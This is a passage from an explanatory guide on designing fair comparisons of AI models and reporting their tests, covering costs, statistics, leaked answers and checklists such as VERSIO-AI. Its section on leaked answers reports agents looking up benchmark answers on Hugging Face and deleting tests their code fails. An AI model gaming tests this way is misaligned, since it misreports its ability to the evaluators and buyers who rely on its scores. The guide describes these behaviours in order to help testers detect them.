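The Oxford study of health advice is a different kind of case because it examined how people use a chatbot. Bean, Payne and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. They randomly assigned participants to use either one of three models or whatever they would normally use at home.

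The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the full scenarios directly. People who used the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, no more often than the control group. Participants often left out details, and even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, many did not include it in their answer.

A model with perfect medical knowledge could have raised the 94.9% by only about five points, so most of the gap had other causes. The models had more room to improve at choosing where to seek help. On their own they chose correctly only 56.3% of the time, and participants who used them chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time. That part of the result may depend more on the model's age.

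### What ages fast and what lasts

Claims that no model can do something go out of date most easily, because one new model or harness can refute them. Exact thresholds also age quickly. "Models fail at eight disks" was out of date for some systems within months, while "accuracy falls as unaided solutions get longer" still held for frontier models in 2026. Even a lasting weakness can stop mattering in practice if nearly everyone uses the model with a tool that avoids it.

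Findings last longer when their cause lies outside the model. River Crossing with six pairs and a boat for three has no solution, so no future model will pass that test. People who leave out symptoms will probably keep doing so with the next chatbot, unless its makers design it to ask. But people's habits can change quickly too. METR found that within a year many developers had become unwilling to work without AI, which made its early 2025 comparison harder to repeat.

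If a model really solved a problem in 2025, it will always be true that AI could solve it then. But a company that relies on the same product today still has to check whether it can solve the problem, because the product may now run a different model, with a lower effort setting and a new instruction to keep its answers short.

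## How should a fair comparison be designed?

In a fair comparison, the tester gives every system a reasonable chance to succeed and judges them all by the same standard. Fairness depends mostly on what the tester decides before the first run. Suppose a small law firm uses a cheap model to find termination clauses in contracts and wonders whether a stronger, more expensive model would be worth the money.

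### State the claim and choose the systems

"The strong model is better" is too vague to test. The firm could instead claim that, given a contract from its own files and no human help, the strong model finds every termination clause more often than the cheap one does. This claim specifies the task, the conditions and what counts as success. It also determines which systems to test. The firm needs to test only the two models it might use, whereas a claim about the best AI for contracts would require testing the leading models in that field on the test date.

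*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises testers to write down before they begin why they are running a test and exactly what it should measure. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. The guide warns that automatic marking can tempt testers to measure whatever a machine can easily mark. A program can count the clauses a model found, but it can't easily judge whether the model's summary would mislead a client. The guide therefore recommends checking automatic marks against human ones on a sample of answers.

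The test should also resemble the way people will use the system. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) distinguishes researchers, who want to know what made a model better, from buyers, who want to know which system to use. A test designed for researchers can mislead buyers. NovelQA, for example, gives a model a whole novel and asks all the questions about it at once. A reader would probably ask them one at a time, and the model would have to process the novel again each time. The paper compared giving the model the whole novel with retrieving only the relevant passages, and found the two about equally accurate. Retrieval cost half as much under NovelQA's procedure, but less than a twentieth as much when the questions were asked separately.

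### Same settings or best settings?

A tester can give every model the same settings or look for the best settings for each. Identical settings are easy to describe and repeat, but they may suit one model better than another. Tuning each model separately avoids this problem, but then a model can win because the tester worked harder on its prompt.

Giving every model the same prompt can favor some models over others. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) tested four prompt styles on four models, with the task of identifying the values expressed in a sentence. Three models did best when the prompt defined each value, but Qwen 2.5 7B did best with a plain instruction. Using any one style for all four would have left at least one model below its best score.

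Setting everything to the maximum doesn't solve the problem either, because more reasoning can lower accuracy. In a later version of *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5.4 was scored from 0 to 1 on a text-classification task. It scored 0.89 with reasoning off and 0.86 at medium effort, even though medium effort used about 50 times as many tokens. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks and found that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most cases. They also found that a shared instruction can affect models differently. When agents were told not to guess on one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld a correct answer because it wasn't sure enough.

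The international network's guide offers a sensible way to resolve the conflict. Marking should always be identical, with the same criteria and the same markers for every model. The settings that produce the answers should depend on the question:

| Question | Fair settings |
|---|---|
| Which model works better with the prompt we already use? | That prompt and the same tools for both |
| What do ordinary users get? | Each product's defaults |
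| What is each model capable of? | The best settings found for each, after equal effort |
| Does reasoning help this model? | Identical settings except for reasoning |

The law firm could reasonably choose either the first or the third row. The first is more realistic if the firm will never rewrite its prompt, and the third is more realistic if it would adapt the prompt before using a new model.

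Epoch AI uses both approaches. It runs its own benchmarks with consistent settings across models, but for the ECI it uses each model's best results. That suits an index of capability, although a model tested at five settings has more chances of a lucky high score than one tested at a single setting.

Another option is to average over several prompts. *Measured or Real?* (2026) gave 15 small open models every question in 16 versions, combining four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the answer options. It concluded that a ranking of models must be reported with its prompt setting. An average shows which model does better across a range of prompts, but it may understate what a user with one good prompt would get.

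Scores from different testers often meet neither standard. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* reports that Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4, it used all 500 problems, removed the tool and turned reasoning off. For Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on. Part of any difference between those scores may therefore come from the changes in method.

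The hardware can also affect results. Anthropic explains that if a test machine enforces its memory limit too strictly, a brief spike in memory use can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded. The safest course is to rerun all the models in the same setup, but testers of agents have rarely done this. Kapoor and colleagues found that only two of the nine benchmarks on their leaderboard had earlier results for four or more of their models in the same harness.

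### Tune on separate tasks

A tester who tries many prompts on the final test and reports the best score is partly reporting luck. Suppose 20 prompts each give a model a 60% chance of success on each of 100 tasks. The best of the 20 will score about 69% on average. If the tester tried only one prompt on an equally capable second model, the first could appear to lead by nine points.

The solution is to choose settings on one set of tasks and measure results on another. The international network suggests using two to five tasks for first experiments and, as a rule of thumb, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, with no overlap. These percentages suit a large benchmark better than a small one. If the firm split its 100 contracts this way, it would have only 20 to 30 for the final comparison, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. It would do better to tune on another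 30 contracts from its files and keep all 100 for the test. Each model should get the same number of tuning attempts.

### What does a high score cost?

Two well-configured models can still differ in how much they spend. Kapoor and colleagues showed in *AI Agents That Matter* how misleading a score can be if the tester ignores this. They took three elaborate programming agents, which debugged their code, reflected on mistakes or explored alternative solutions, and tested them on HumanEval, a set of 164 short coding problems. They compared the agents with three simple methods:

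- Retrying called the same model up to five times until its code passed the example tests.
- "Warming" did the same but increased the randomness of the answers each time.
- Escalation started with a cheap model and moved to more expensive ones only after a failure.

Warming was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. One agent cost over 50 times as much as warming, and the other two cost over 50% more. Their developers had not compared them with these simple methods, so nobody could tell whether debugging and reflection had helped or the agents had just had more tries. HumanEval is easy by current standards, and the researchers accepted that debugging and reflection might help on harder problems.

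Kapoor and colleagues also cited an extreme case of retrying. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, solved close to 0% of problems with a single attempt at each, over 15% with a thousand and over 30% with a million. If a leaderboard has no spending limit, its top entry may be the one that cost the most to run. Kapoor and colleagues therefore argued that even testers who care only about which design is best should control for cost.

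### Four ways to set the budget

In July 2026, METR reviewed the main ways to combine score and spending. The review starts from capability curves, which plot score against a budget of money, tokens or time. In an invented example, two models work on a programming project marked out of 100. A human expert would need $200 worth of time to reach 50 points and $400 worth to reach 75.

| Spending | Model A | Model B |
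|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40 | 25 |
| $10 | 50 | 50 |
| $100 | 50 | 75 |

Most benchmarks report each model's score at a fixed spending limit. Model A could win by 15 points with a $1 limit, while Model B could win by 25 with a $100 limit. This measure works well if both models' scores level off at low spending. If they don't, the person who sets the limit may also decide the winner.

Comparing models at their plateaus, where more spending brings little improvement, avoids setting an arbitrary spending limit. Model A plateaus at a score of 50. Model B has no plateau score because it was still improving at $100, and METR points out that a curve may never level off.

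Spending at a fixed score is the least money a model needs to reach a chosen target. Both models need $10 to reach 50 points, so they are equal by this measure, even though B can score much higher. If the target is 75, B needs $100 and A cannot reach it at any price. Researchers often use this measure to track falling prices, but it can miss progress when a new model reaches scores no earlier model could.

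Human-relative cost divides the cost for a person to reach the target by the cost for the model. At 50 points, a person costs 20 times as much as either model, but at 75 points, only four times as much as Model B. The ratio is the same for every target only if the model's curve matches the human one with every cost reduced by the same factor. Otherwise, a tester can make a model look better or worse by choosing a different target. Unlike some of the other human comparisons that METR reviewed, this measure still works when a model beats people at every budget.

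Comparisons with people are also unfair if the budgets differ too much. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* gives the example of PaperBench, in which agents try to replicate machine-learning papers. In the original study, people with doctorates scored about twice as high as the best agent, but they had four times as long. The post proposes letting an agent spend until it stops improving or, if cost matters, until it has spent more than a person would on the same task. So if a paralegal's time on a contract costs the law firm $30, the firm has little reason to test larger budgets.

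Testers also have to decide whether to tell an agent its budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) set a spending limit on each cybersecurity task but did not tell the agents. As with AISI's curves, the same runs then gave the success rate at every lower limit. But an agent that knows it has $1 may work differently from one that has spent the first $1 of a $100 budget. METR thinks that people and agents should ideally both know their budgets, though it says it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

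### Plotting performance against spending

A tester can publish a model's performance across a range of computing budgets instead of choosing one. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Noam Brown argued that single-number benchmarks hide trends in both capability and safety. Longer reasoning, harnesses and teams of agents all raise performance by using more computing. He proposed plotting performance against computing instead. He also wanted companies to update their preparedness frameworks, the rules they use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, to allow for realistic use with large amounts of computing, since an attacker with a large budget will not stop at a benchmark's usual token limit.

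The horizontal axis of such a curve can show tokens, money or time, and the choice can change which model looks better. Suppose that an older and a newer model both reach the same score on a task:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 10 million | 4 million |
| Price per million tokens | $2 | $6 |
| Cost | $20 | $24 |
| Time | 50 minutes | 25 minutes |

The newer model is better on tokens and time, and the older one is slightly better on money. Each axis also has a weakness:

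- Tokens are not the same unit for every model. Companies divide text into tokens differently, and a token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model.
- Money is what a buyer cares about, but prices change and may include discounts or large profit margins. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting token counts as well, so that readers can recalculate the cost at current prices.
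- Time depends on the hardware and on how busy the servers are. It also hides parallel work, since five agents working at once may finish as quickly as one but cost five times as much.

These charts usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each step multiplies the spending by the same factor. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that a straight line on such a chart means each further percentage point costs exponentially more. If a model scores 50% with $1, 60% with $10 and 70% with $100, the line is straight, but the first ten-point gain cost $9 and the second cost $90.

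### The cost of a correct answer

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine price and accuracy in a single number:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / chance that the attempt succeeds

If attempts are independent, a model with a 10% chance of success on each needs ten attempts on average, so its cost-of-pass is ten times the cost of an attempt. Suppose the law firm tries both models on its most complicated contracts, and a lawyer's check of each answer costs $1.

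| | Cheap model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $0.05 | $0.60 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 80% |
| Cost per success | $0.50 | $0.75 |
| Cost per success, with checking | $10.50 | $2.00 |

The cheap model is the better choice if the cost of checking answers is ignored. When that cost is included, it costs more than five times as much as the strong one, because the firm has to pay a lawyer to reject nine bad answers for every good one. The strong model is the better choice once a check costs more than about 3 cents, so the cheap model saves money only if a computer can check answers almost for free, as it often can with code. Erol and colleagues left checking costs out of their main results but explained how to add them.

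One study calculated what each model would cost on several benchmarks if a human expert took over whenever that was cheaper. The cheapest kind of model depended on the task. For adding two-digit numbers, the small Llama-3.1-8B cost about 0.005 cents per problem, roughly 400 times less than the reasoning model o1. For hard competition mathematics, Llama with an expert cost $15.33 per problem, while the reasoning model o3-mini with an expert cost $2.03. These models are now old, but a test of accuracy alone or price alone would have missed the pattern.

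Cost-of-pass is misleading if the attempts aren't independent. A model with 10% accuracy might have a one-in-ten chance on every contract, or it might always succeed on one contract in ten and always fail on the others. In the second case, retries would never help with the other nine. Erol and colleagues avoid this by defining the measure separately for each problem, with an infinite cost for any a model never solves. The firm should do the same, which means running each contract several times.

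Even then, a useless model can score well on the measure. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time and costs almost nothing. When Erol and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to guess on GPQA-Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the cost was about 0.02 cents per question, compared with $8.07 for the best real model. But a user who couldn't already recognize the right answer would gain nothing from the guesses. The researchers suggest shuffling the options and requiring the same answer each time, or penalizing wrong answers.

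### One attempt or any of several?

When a tester runs each task five times, "success" can mean three different things. For a model with a 60% chance of success on every attempt, they give very different results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average success of a single attempt | 60% |
| At least one success in five attempts | 99% |
| Success in all five attempts | 8% |

A model's average score over repeated attempts shows what someone can expect from asking once. Success in at least one of *k* attempts, often written pass@*k*, is useful if something can reliably pick out the good answer. Success in every attempt matters to a firm that wants to file the results without checking them. A comparison is unfair if one model is scored on its best of five attempts and the other on a single attempt.

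In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues reported both average and best-of-five scores for nine models from 2024 and early 2025. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o averaged 48.1% and o1 averaged 76.7%. When a question counted as correct if any of five attempts was right, GPT-4o's score rose to 74.2%, close to o1's average. But the questions have four options, and five independent blind guesses would include the right one 76% of the time. GPT-4o's best-of-five score is therefore no evidence that it knew nearly as much as o1.

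With extra attempts, GPT-4o rose only from 13.0% to 35.1% on logic puzzles without answer options, while o1 averaged 88.9%. This comparison is a much better test of how far extra attempts could close the gap between the models.

Repeated runs also make the average more precise. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives the example of a hypothetical test with 198 questions. The test could reliably detect only differences of at least 13.2 percentage points with one answer per question from each of two models, and at least 7.5 points with ten. Each additional run helps less because more runs can't remove the uncertainty from having only 198 questions.

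Some testers try to avoid random variation by setting the temperature, one of the sampling settings, to zero. Miller advises against this unless the tester wants to study the model at that setting. At zero, the model always chooses its most likely answer, so its accuracy on a true-or-false question it usually gets right 60% of the time rises to 100%, and its accuracy on one it gets right 40% of the time falls to 0%. The results vary less from run to run but no longer describe the model as people use it.

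### Compare the models on the same tasks

Suppose that the firm now tests both models on 100 ordinary contracts. The cheap model succeeds on 60 and the strong one on 70.

| | Strong model succeeds | Strong model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model succeeds | 55 | 5 |
| Cheap model fails | 15 | 25 |

The firm wants to know whether the ten-point lead would hold for its other contracts. A standard error measures how much a result would typically vary if the firm drew a new sample of the same size. Using only the two totals, the standard error of the difference is:

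√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 100) = 0.067, or 6.7 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from −3.1 to +23.1 points. This range includes zero, so the firm could not rule out that the models are equally good.

But this calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of contracts, one of which might have been easier. Both models read the same 100, so that can't have happened. A paired comparison uses the difference on each contract. It is +1 on the 15 contracts that only the strong model got right, −1 on the five that only the cheap model got right, and 0 on the other 80. These differences have a variance of 0.192, which gives:

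√(0.192 / 100) = 0.044, or 4.4 points

The interval now runs from +1.4 to +18.6 points, which excludes zero. Once the firm accounts for which contracts each model got right, the same answers are fairly good evidence that the strong model is better.

The firm can check this by looking only at the 20 contracts on which the models differed. If the models were equally good, each of these would be like a coin toss, and a split of 15 to 5 or wider, in either direction, would happen about 4% of the time.

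Miller recommends the paired method whenever two models have answered the same questions. It narrows the interval because models tend to miss the same questions. If instead the cheap model had solved 30 contracts that the strong one missed, and the strong one had solved 40 that the cheap one missed, the totals would still be 60 and 70, but the paired interval would be wider than the unpaired one.

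Even a test with 100 tasks has only about a 63% chance of detecting the strong model's lead if the true lead is ten points. Miller estimates that a tester needs about 1,000 independent questions to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time.

Ten questions about one contract are not independent, so they provide less information than one question about each of ten contracts. Five runs of the same task are not independent tasks either, so the tester should first average the runs for each task and then calculate the error from the task averages. For groups of related questions, Miller recommends a correction that tripled the standard error on one reading test. Many testers omit such corrections. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small. *evalci* (2026) notes that two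 tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

### Check for leaked answers

Besides remembering answers from its training data, a model may look them up during the test. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to help search the logs of their 2025 leaderboard and found that some agents, instead of solving the problem, had looked for the benchmark on Hugging Face, where developers share models and data. They also found that leaked data had invalidated one customer-service agent's results, on which they had already spent a significant amount of money.

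People can build the answers into a harness too. *AI Agents That Matter*, by Kapoor and colleagues, describes how the leading agent on WebArena, a test of web browsing, relied on fixed instructions for particular tasks. To find a user's profile, for example, it added a set ending to the site's address. That was reasonable for its developers, who wanted to automate known tasks, but a buyer might have wrongly expected the same success on other websites. Of the 17 agent benchmarks the paper examined, seven had no separate set of hidden tasks and no stated plan to add one.

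Agents may delete tests that their code fails, or find a solution file left in the test folder. The international network recommends turning off internet access unless the task needs it, isolating the test environment and reading the records of individual runs. Evaluators can also keep the questions secret. NIST, the US standards agency, has launched a program to test models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

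The law firm has an advantage if its contracts have never been online. If it uses public contracts instead, it can change a detail in each one, such as turning a 30-day notice period into 45 days. A model that still answers "30 days" may have memorized the original. If the firm finds that one model looked up some answers, it should remove web access and rerun both models on all 100 contracts. Dropping only the affected contracts could bias the result, because a model may be most likely to look up the answers it can't work out.

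## What should a report disclose, and when should a test be repeated?

Readers can judge or repeat a test only if the report states which system the tester used and how. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 85 papers on language models from two software-engineering conferences in 2024. Of the 18 studies that used OpenAI's models and shared their materials, only five shared enough for someone else to run them, and none of those five reruns fully reproduced the original results.

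Better reporting would not have prevented all of these failures, because companies change and retire models and the same prompt can produce different answers. But a reader who doesn't know the original model version, prompt and settings can't tell what caused a different result.

### The VERSIO-AI checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor, who audited how far published studies lag the frontier, also wrote a checklist for future ones. VERSIO-AI v1.2 has 13 items in four blocks, with its three core items in bold here:

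| Block | Items |
|---|---|
| Identification | **1. Exact model version, as the provider names it**; 2. Provider and access method; 3. Dates of access or testing |
| Tier and comparison | 4. Tier within the model family, and the reason for choosing it; **5. Declared capability frame**; 6. Comparator, if any, with its type and version |
| Configuration | **7. Reasoning mode**; 8. Reasoning effort or thinking budget; 9. Tools and retrieval; 10. Harness and multi-turn structure; 11. Prompting strategy |
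| Evaluation and interpretation | 12. Sampling settings and number of runs; 13. Match between conclusion and evidence |

The capability frame is what researchers claim their result is about: the frontier, the systems people actually use, or one tier. Researchers who test gpt-5.4-mini fail this item if they present the result as being about the frontier, but pass if they present it as being about a system in everyday use. The reasoning item applies only to models with a reasoning mode. Gringras and Salahshoor put it in the core because most papers since 2024 have left it out.

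They propose that journals reject a paper without review if it lacks any of the three core items. They estimate that these items would take about 500 characters, or two sentences, in a typical methods section.

However, under a different rule in the specification that accompanies the checklist, journals would reject papers that lack the exact version or the test date. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they have not yet reconciled the two rules. A paper that gave the version, capability frame and reasoning mode but no date would pass under the checklist but be rejected under the specification.

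The test date seems important enough to belong in the core. It determines which stronger models the researchers could have used, and missing dates were the largest source of uncertainty in the audit. Readers can infer the earliest possible test date from a dated snapshot, but they learn very little from a product name such as "ChatGPT" without a date.

VERSIO-AI is still a proposal. Gringras and Salahshoor invited comments for 60 days after the September 2026 version of their paper and expected to revise the items on capability frame and sampling.

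### How other guidelines compare

Medical researchers have several checklists. MI-CLEAR-LLM covers studies of how accurately language models perform medical tasks. *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025) expanded it from chatbots to include models that researchers use through an API or run themselves. For software engineering, Baltes and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers, wrote eight guidelines that separate requirements from recommendations.

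| Detail | VERSIO-AI | MI-CLEAR-LLM, 2025 | Baltes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Core item | Included | Required |
| Test date | Included | Included for proprietary models | Required |
| Reasoning mode | Core item | No item | Required if the researchers set it |
| Choice of model | Tier and reason for choosing it | No item on tier | Explanation recommended |
| Prompts | Strategy | Full text of representative prompts | All prompts, with exceptions for confidential material |
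| Repeated runs | Number of runs | Number of runs and how researchers combined them | Recommended, with the spread of results |
| Leaked test data | No item | Included | Discussion recommended |
| Open-weight model for comparison | No item | No item | Recommended |

VERSIO-AI is the best of the three for working out how a tested model relates to the frontier. The other two are better for repeating the test because they cover the wording of prompts. Testers of agents should also report the total token budget, which neither VERSIO-AI nor MI-CLEAR-LLM lists as a separate item.

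TRIPOD-LLM is much longer, with 19 main items and 50 subitems. Gringras and Salahshoor describe it as a guideline for clinical prediction models, and argue that no existing medical guideline fits the most common kind of test, in which researchers try an off-the-shelf model on a practical task. Park and colleagues argue that the broader medical guidelines, which cover a whole paper from title to conclusions, give too little attention to how a study chose and used its model.

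Bin Tareaf and colleagues write that two medical guidelines, TRIPOD-LLM and CHART (which covers studies of chatbots), already require researchers to identify the model, so journals only need to enforce the rule when authors submit a paper. Readers would still need to know the model's settings. REFINE, another medical checklist, includes the model's release date and training cutoff, which would save readers from looking up how old it was.

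Authors can report only what companies let them see. In an example from Park and colleagues, a chat window labeled "gpt-4o" might be running any of three snapshots from May, August and November 2024. OpenAI supplies a "fingerprint" that helps researchers detect changes in the system behind its API, but they can't use it to go back to an earlier version. Only some companies publish the hidden instructions in their products. Disclosure by developers also seems to be getting worse. Gringras and Salahshoor note that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 over its last two editions. Baltes and colleagues advise researchers to report whatever a commercial product shows them and to list the rest as a limitation.

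### What medical papers report in practice

*Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (Ko, Heo and colleagues, 2025) checked 159 papers against the original MI-CLEAR-LLM list. The papers appeared between November 2022 and June 2024 in journals ranked in the top 10% of their specialty.

| Detail | Share of papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Version | 96.9% |
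| Manufacturer | 91.8% |
| Training cutoff | 54.1% |
| Date of the queries | 50.9% |
| Exact prompt wording | 49.1% |
| Whether each question had its own chat | 34.0% |
| How the researchers handled randomness | 15.1% |
| Whether test data overlapped with data used for training or prompt development | 13.2% |
| Whether the model had web access | 6.3% |

The checklist came out in September 2024, after all of these papers, so the figures show what researchers reported before they had it. The 6.3% for web access may make the reporting look worse than it was, because many early models had no web access and their testers may have seen no reason to mention it. But when a paper doesn't mention web access, a later reader can't tell whether the model lacked it or the paper left out the detail.

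The 96.9% figure for versions probably overstates how well papers reported them. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a second audit, found the exact version in only 27.6% of 246 radiology papers. Radiology is unlikely to explain the difference, since all 18 radiology papers in Ko's sample gave a version. More likely, the first team accepted a name such as "GPT-4" and the second required something more precise. Three researchers worked on both audits, so even people who know the checklist well may apply the word "version" differently. VERSIO-AI's wording, "to the exact identifier the provider exposes", leaves less room for differing interpretations.

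Suh and colleagues also compared papers from before and after 25 July 2024, when TRIPOD-LLM appeared online. The share that gave the exact version hardly changed, from 26.6% to 28.7%, and the share that gave the access date went from 37.1% to 34.4%. The share that gave full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%, although more of the later papers gave partial prompts.

This is weak evidence that guidelines don't work, because the later group ended in December 2024 and researchers had probably finished many of those studies before they could read the new guideline. It does suggest that publishing a checklist has little immediate effect unless journals enforce it.

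### Rewriting a methods section

Suppose that the law firm with the termination clauses publishes a test of its cheap model. A vague report might read:

> We used Claude to find termination clauses in 100 contracts.

A complete version could be:

> From 9 to 11 March 2026 we sent 100 commercial contracts to claude-sonnet-4-6 through Anthropic's API. The contracts have never been online. Sonnet is the middle tier of the Claude family, and we chose it because the firm already uses it. Thinking was off, the model had no tools or web access, and we added no harness. We left the temperature at its default of 1 and capped each answer at 2,000 tokens. We sent each contract five times, each in a new conversation, with the prompt in Appendix A, which we had developed on 30 other contracts. A lawyer marked every answer, and we report the average of the five runs.

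This takes fewer than 130 words. The firm gives the temperature even though it didn't change it, because a company can change a default later. If the firm had room for only the three core items of VERSIO-AI, it could write:

> We tested claude-sonnet-4-6 with thinking off. Our conclusions concern this tier, not the best AI available.

The short version is enough to prevent the most serious misreading, but nobody could repeat the test from it.

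A tester who uses a chat app needs to report different details. Earlier messages in a chat affect later answers, and the app may remember things from other chats. Park and colleagues therefore prefer an API for independent questions. But a study of what free users get has to use the app, and could describe it like this:

> On 3 December 2026 we entered each question in a new chat in the free Gemini app, with the thinking level at its default. The menu offered only "Auto", so we could not choose the model.

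### Rewriting an abstract's conclusion

Many people will read only the abstract, so it also needs the most important limits. The firm might have concluded:

> AI cannot be trusted to review contracts.

A version that its evidence supports would be:

> In March 2026, we tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 commercial contracts, with thinking off and no tools. It found every termination clause in 60% of attempts. We did not test larger models or other settings, so this result does not show what the best available AI could do.

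A favorable result needs the same treatment. If the model had succeeded in 95% of attempts, "AI can review contracts" would omit the 5% in which it missed a clause and would generalize from termination clauses to all contract review. VERSIO-AI's last item covers whether the conclusion matches the evidence, with different caveats for positive and negative results, but it isn't a core item. A journal that checked only the core items might accept a paper with careful methods even if its abstract claimed too much.

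### When to test again

None of VERSIO-AI's 13 items, MI-CLEAR-LLM's eight categories or the eight guidelines by Baltes and colleagues sets an interval for retesting, so researchers have to choose their own rule for when to repeat a test. Baltes and colleagues do recommend repeated experiments, but they mean running the same study several times to measure random variation.

The simplest rule is to retest on fixed dates. This can catch a silent update or a fault because nobody has to notice a change first. But any interval is somewhat arbitrary. The leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so the frontier would move by more than a full model generation between yearly tests. Retesting everything monthly would mostly repeat the same result.

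The alternative is to retest after a particular event:

| Event | What to run |
|---|---|
| A much stronger model comes out | The new model and the old one, on the same tasks |
| A company announces that it will retire the tested snapshot | The old model, as soon as possible |
| A product gets a new model, default setting or tool | The product as its users now get it |
| Someone is about to make an important decision based on the result | The system that they would use |

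A team could retest once the leading public model is at least 5 points above the model that led at the time of the original test, which would happen about every four months at the recent pace. A team with less money could wait for a lead of 12 points, which would take about ten months. Retesting whenever a new model takes first place would be excessive, because the lead can change several times in a few months. Either team should also retest if a new model makes a large gain on a benchmark that closely resembles the team's task, since a general index can miss such a gain.

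Researchers need to act quickly under the retirement rule because a company may give only 60 days' notice before it retires a model. They should also save every answer when they first run a test, so that they can correct the scores if they later find a marking mistake, even if the model no longer exists.

An open-weight model can help show whether the procedure has changed. Suppose the firm runs the same downloaded model in March and September, and its score rises from 50% to 58%. Its parameters haven't changed, so the rise must come from chance or from a change in the prompt, the marking or the software that runs the model. The firm should find out which before it attributes a similar rise in a closed model to progress. Baltes and colleagues recommend open models partly because they provide a stable reference point, although even a self-hosted model with identical settings doesn't always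 give identical answers.

A company that relies on an AI product should probably combine the two approaches, running a small check every month and a full retest after a major event. The small check will catch only large changes. With 50 tasks and a true success rate of 80%, the score has a standard error of up to 5.7 points, so a three-point drop would be indistinguishable from chance.

### Trials that outlast their models

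Medical trials are especially hard to keep up to date because they take so long. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that researchers either name the newest available model when they register the trial and adapt from there, or design the trial so that the model can be replaced.

Naming the newest model prevents a trial from starting out of date. But if the researchers then kept that model for two years, it would end up about 28 points, or more than two generations, behind the frontier. Treating the model as replaceable addresses this second delay. Because the two proposals address different causes of the lag, researchers could adopt both without first deciding which cause matters more.

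Replacing the model during a trial makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose a trial uses one model in its first year and a better one in its second. The first raises the share of correct diagnoses by 2 percentage points and the second by 10. If each year has the same number of patients, the trial's average benefit is 6 points, which describes neither model. The researchers can report each year separately if access to the AI is randomized throughout the trial. But each estimate then uses half the patients, so its standard error is about 40% larger than the whole trial's.

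The protocol should also specify in advance who can replace the model, when, and what test the new one must pass first. Otherwise, the researchers could switch models when the results looked disappointing. Allowing replacements suits a trial that asks whether doctors do better with an up-to-date assistant. It suits a trial of a particular product less well, because replacing the model would change the product being tested.

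### How much work is this for authors?

Testers can record the version, date and reasoning mode in a few minutes on the day of the test, but may be unable to recover them a year later, especially for a chat app. Publishing every prompt and a full record of each agent's actions takes more work, and confidential material may have to stay private. Baltes and colleagues accept summaries or anonymized examples in such cases, and let authors put most of the detail in supplementary files.

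They are also more lenient than Gringras and Salahshoor about omissions. They treat missing version or configuration details as a reason for minor revisions, and think such omissions rarely justify rejection unless they hide a deeper problem. This seems the better rule, because an author who forgot to mention that thinking was off can add one sentence, and rejecting the paper would waste everyone's time. But if the author can't say which model produced the results, no revision will fix the problem, and a journal has good reason to reject any claim that depends on the model's identity.

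### Who pays for a retest?

Cost is a stronger objection to retesting than to disclosure. Gringras and Salahshoor worry that only a few well-funded laboratories with close ties to industry will be able to test frontier models thoroughly, while independent researchers make do with older models and free access. They propose that research funders pay for API access, but have not estimated how much this would narrow the gap.

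The cost depends heavily on the kind of test. Suppose each of the firm's contracts is 10,000 tokens long and each answer is 2,000. At Claude Fable 5's launch prices, one attempt costs 20 cents, so five attempts at each of 100 contracts cost $100. Paying a lawyer $1 to check each answer would add $500, so free access to the model would save only a sixth of the total cost of this test.

Agents are more expensive to retest. AISI's cybersecurity runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so running each of 100 tasks five times would cost around $5,000. A new trial with human participants could cost far more. Researchers who can't afford a full retest can run the old and new models on a random sample of the original tasks.

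### Ticking the easy boxes

A checklist can also make a poorly reported study look respectable. Ko and colleagues used a checklist with 14 components, and the median paper satisfied six. Across all the papers, the model's name, version and manufacturer made up 45% of the components satisfied. A paper could therefore score three points for writing "OpenAI's GPT-4" and still leave out the prompt, the date and the number of attempts.

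Journals can reduce this problem by looking at each item separately and ignoring the total. Baltes and colleagues suggest a more useful check for prompts, which is whether a new research team could use them exactly as the original team did. A reviewer could apply the same check to the rest of the setup.

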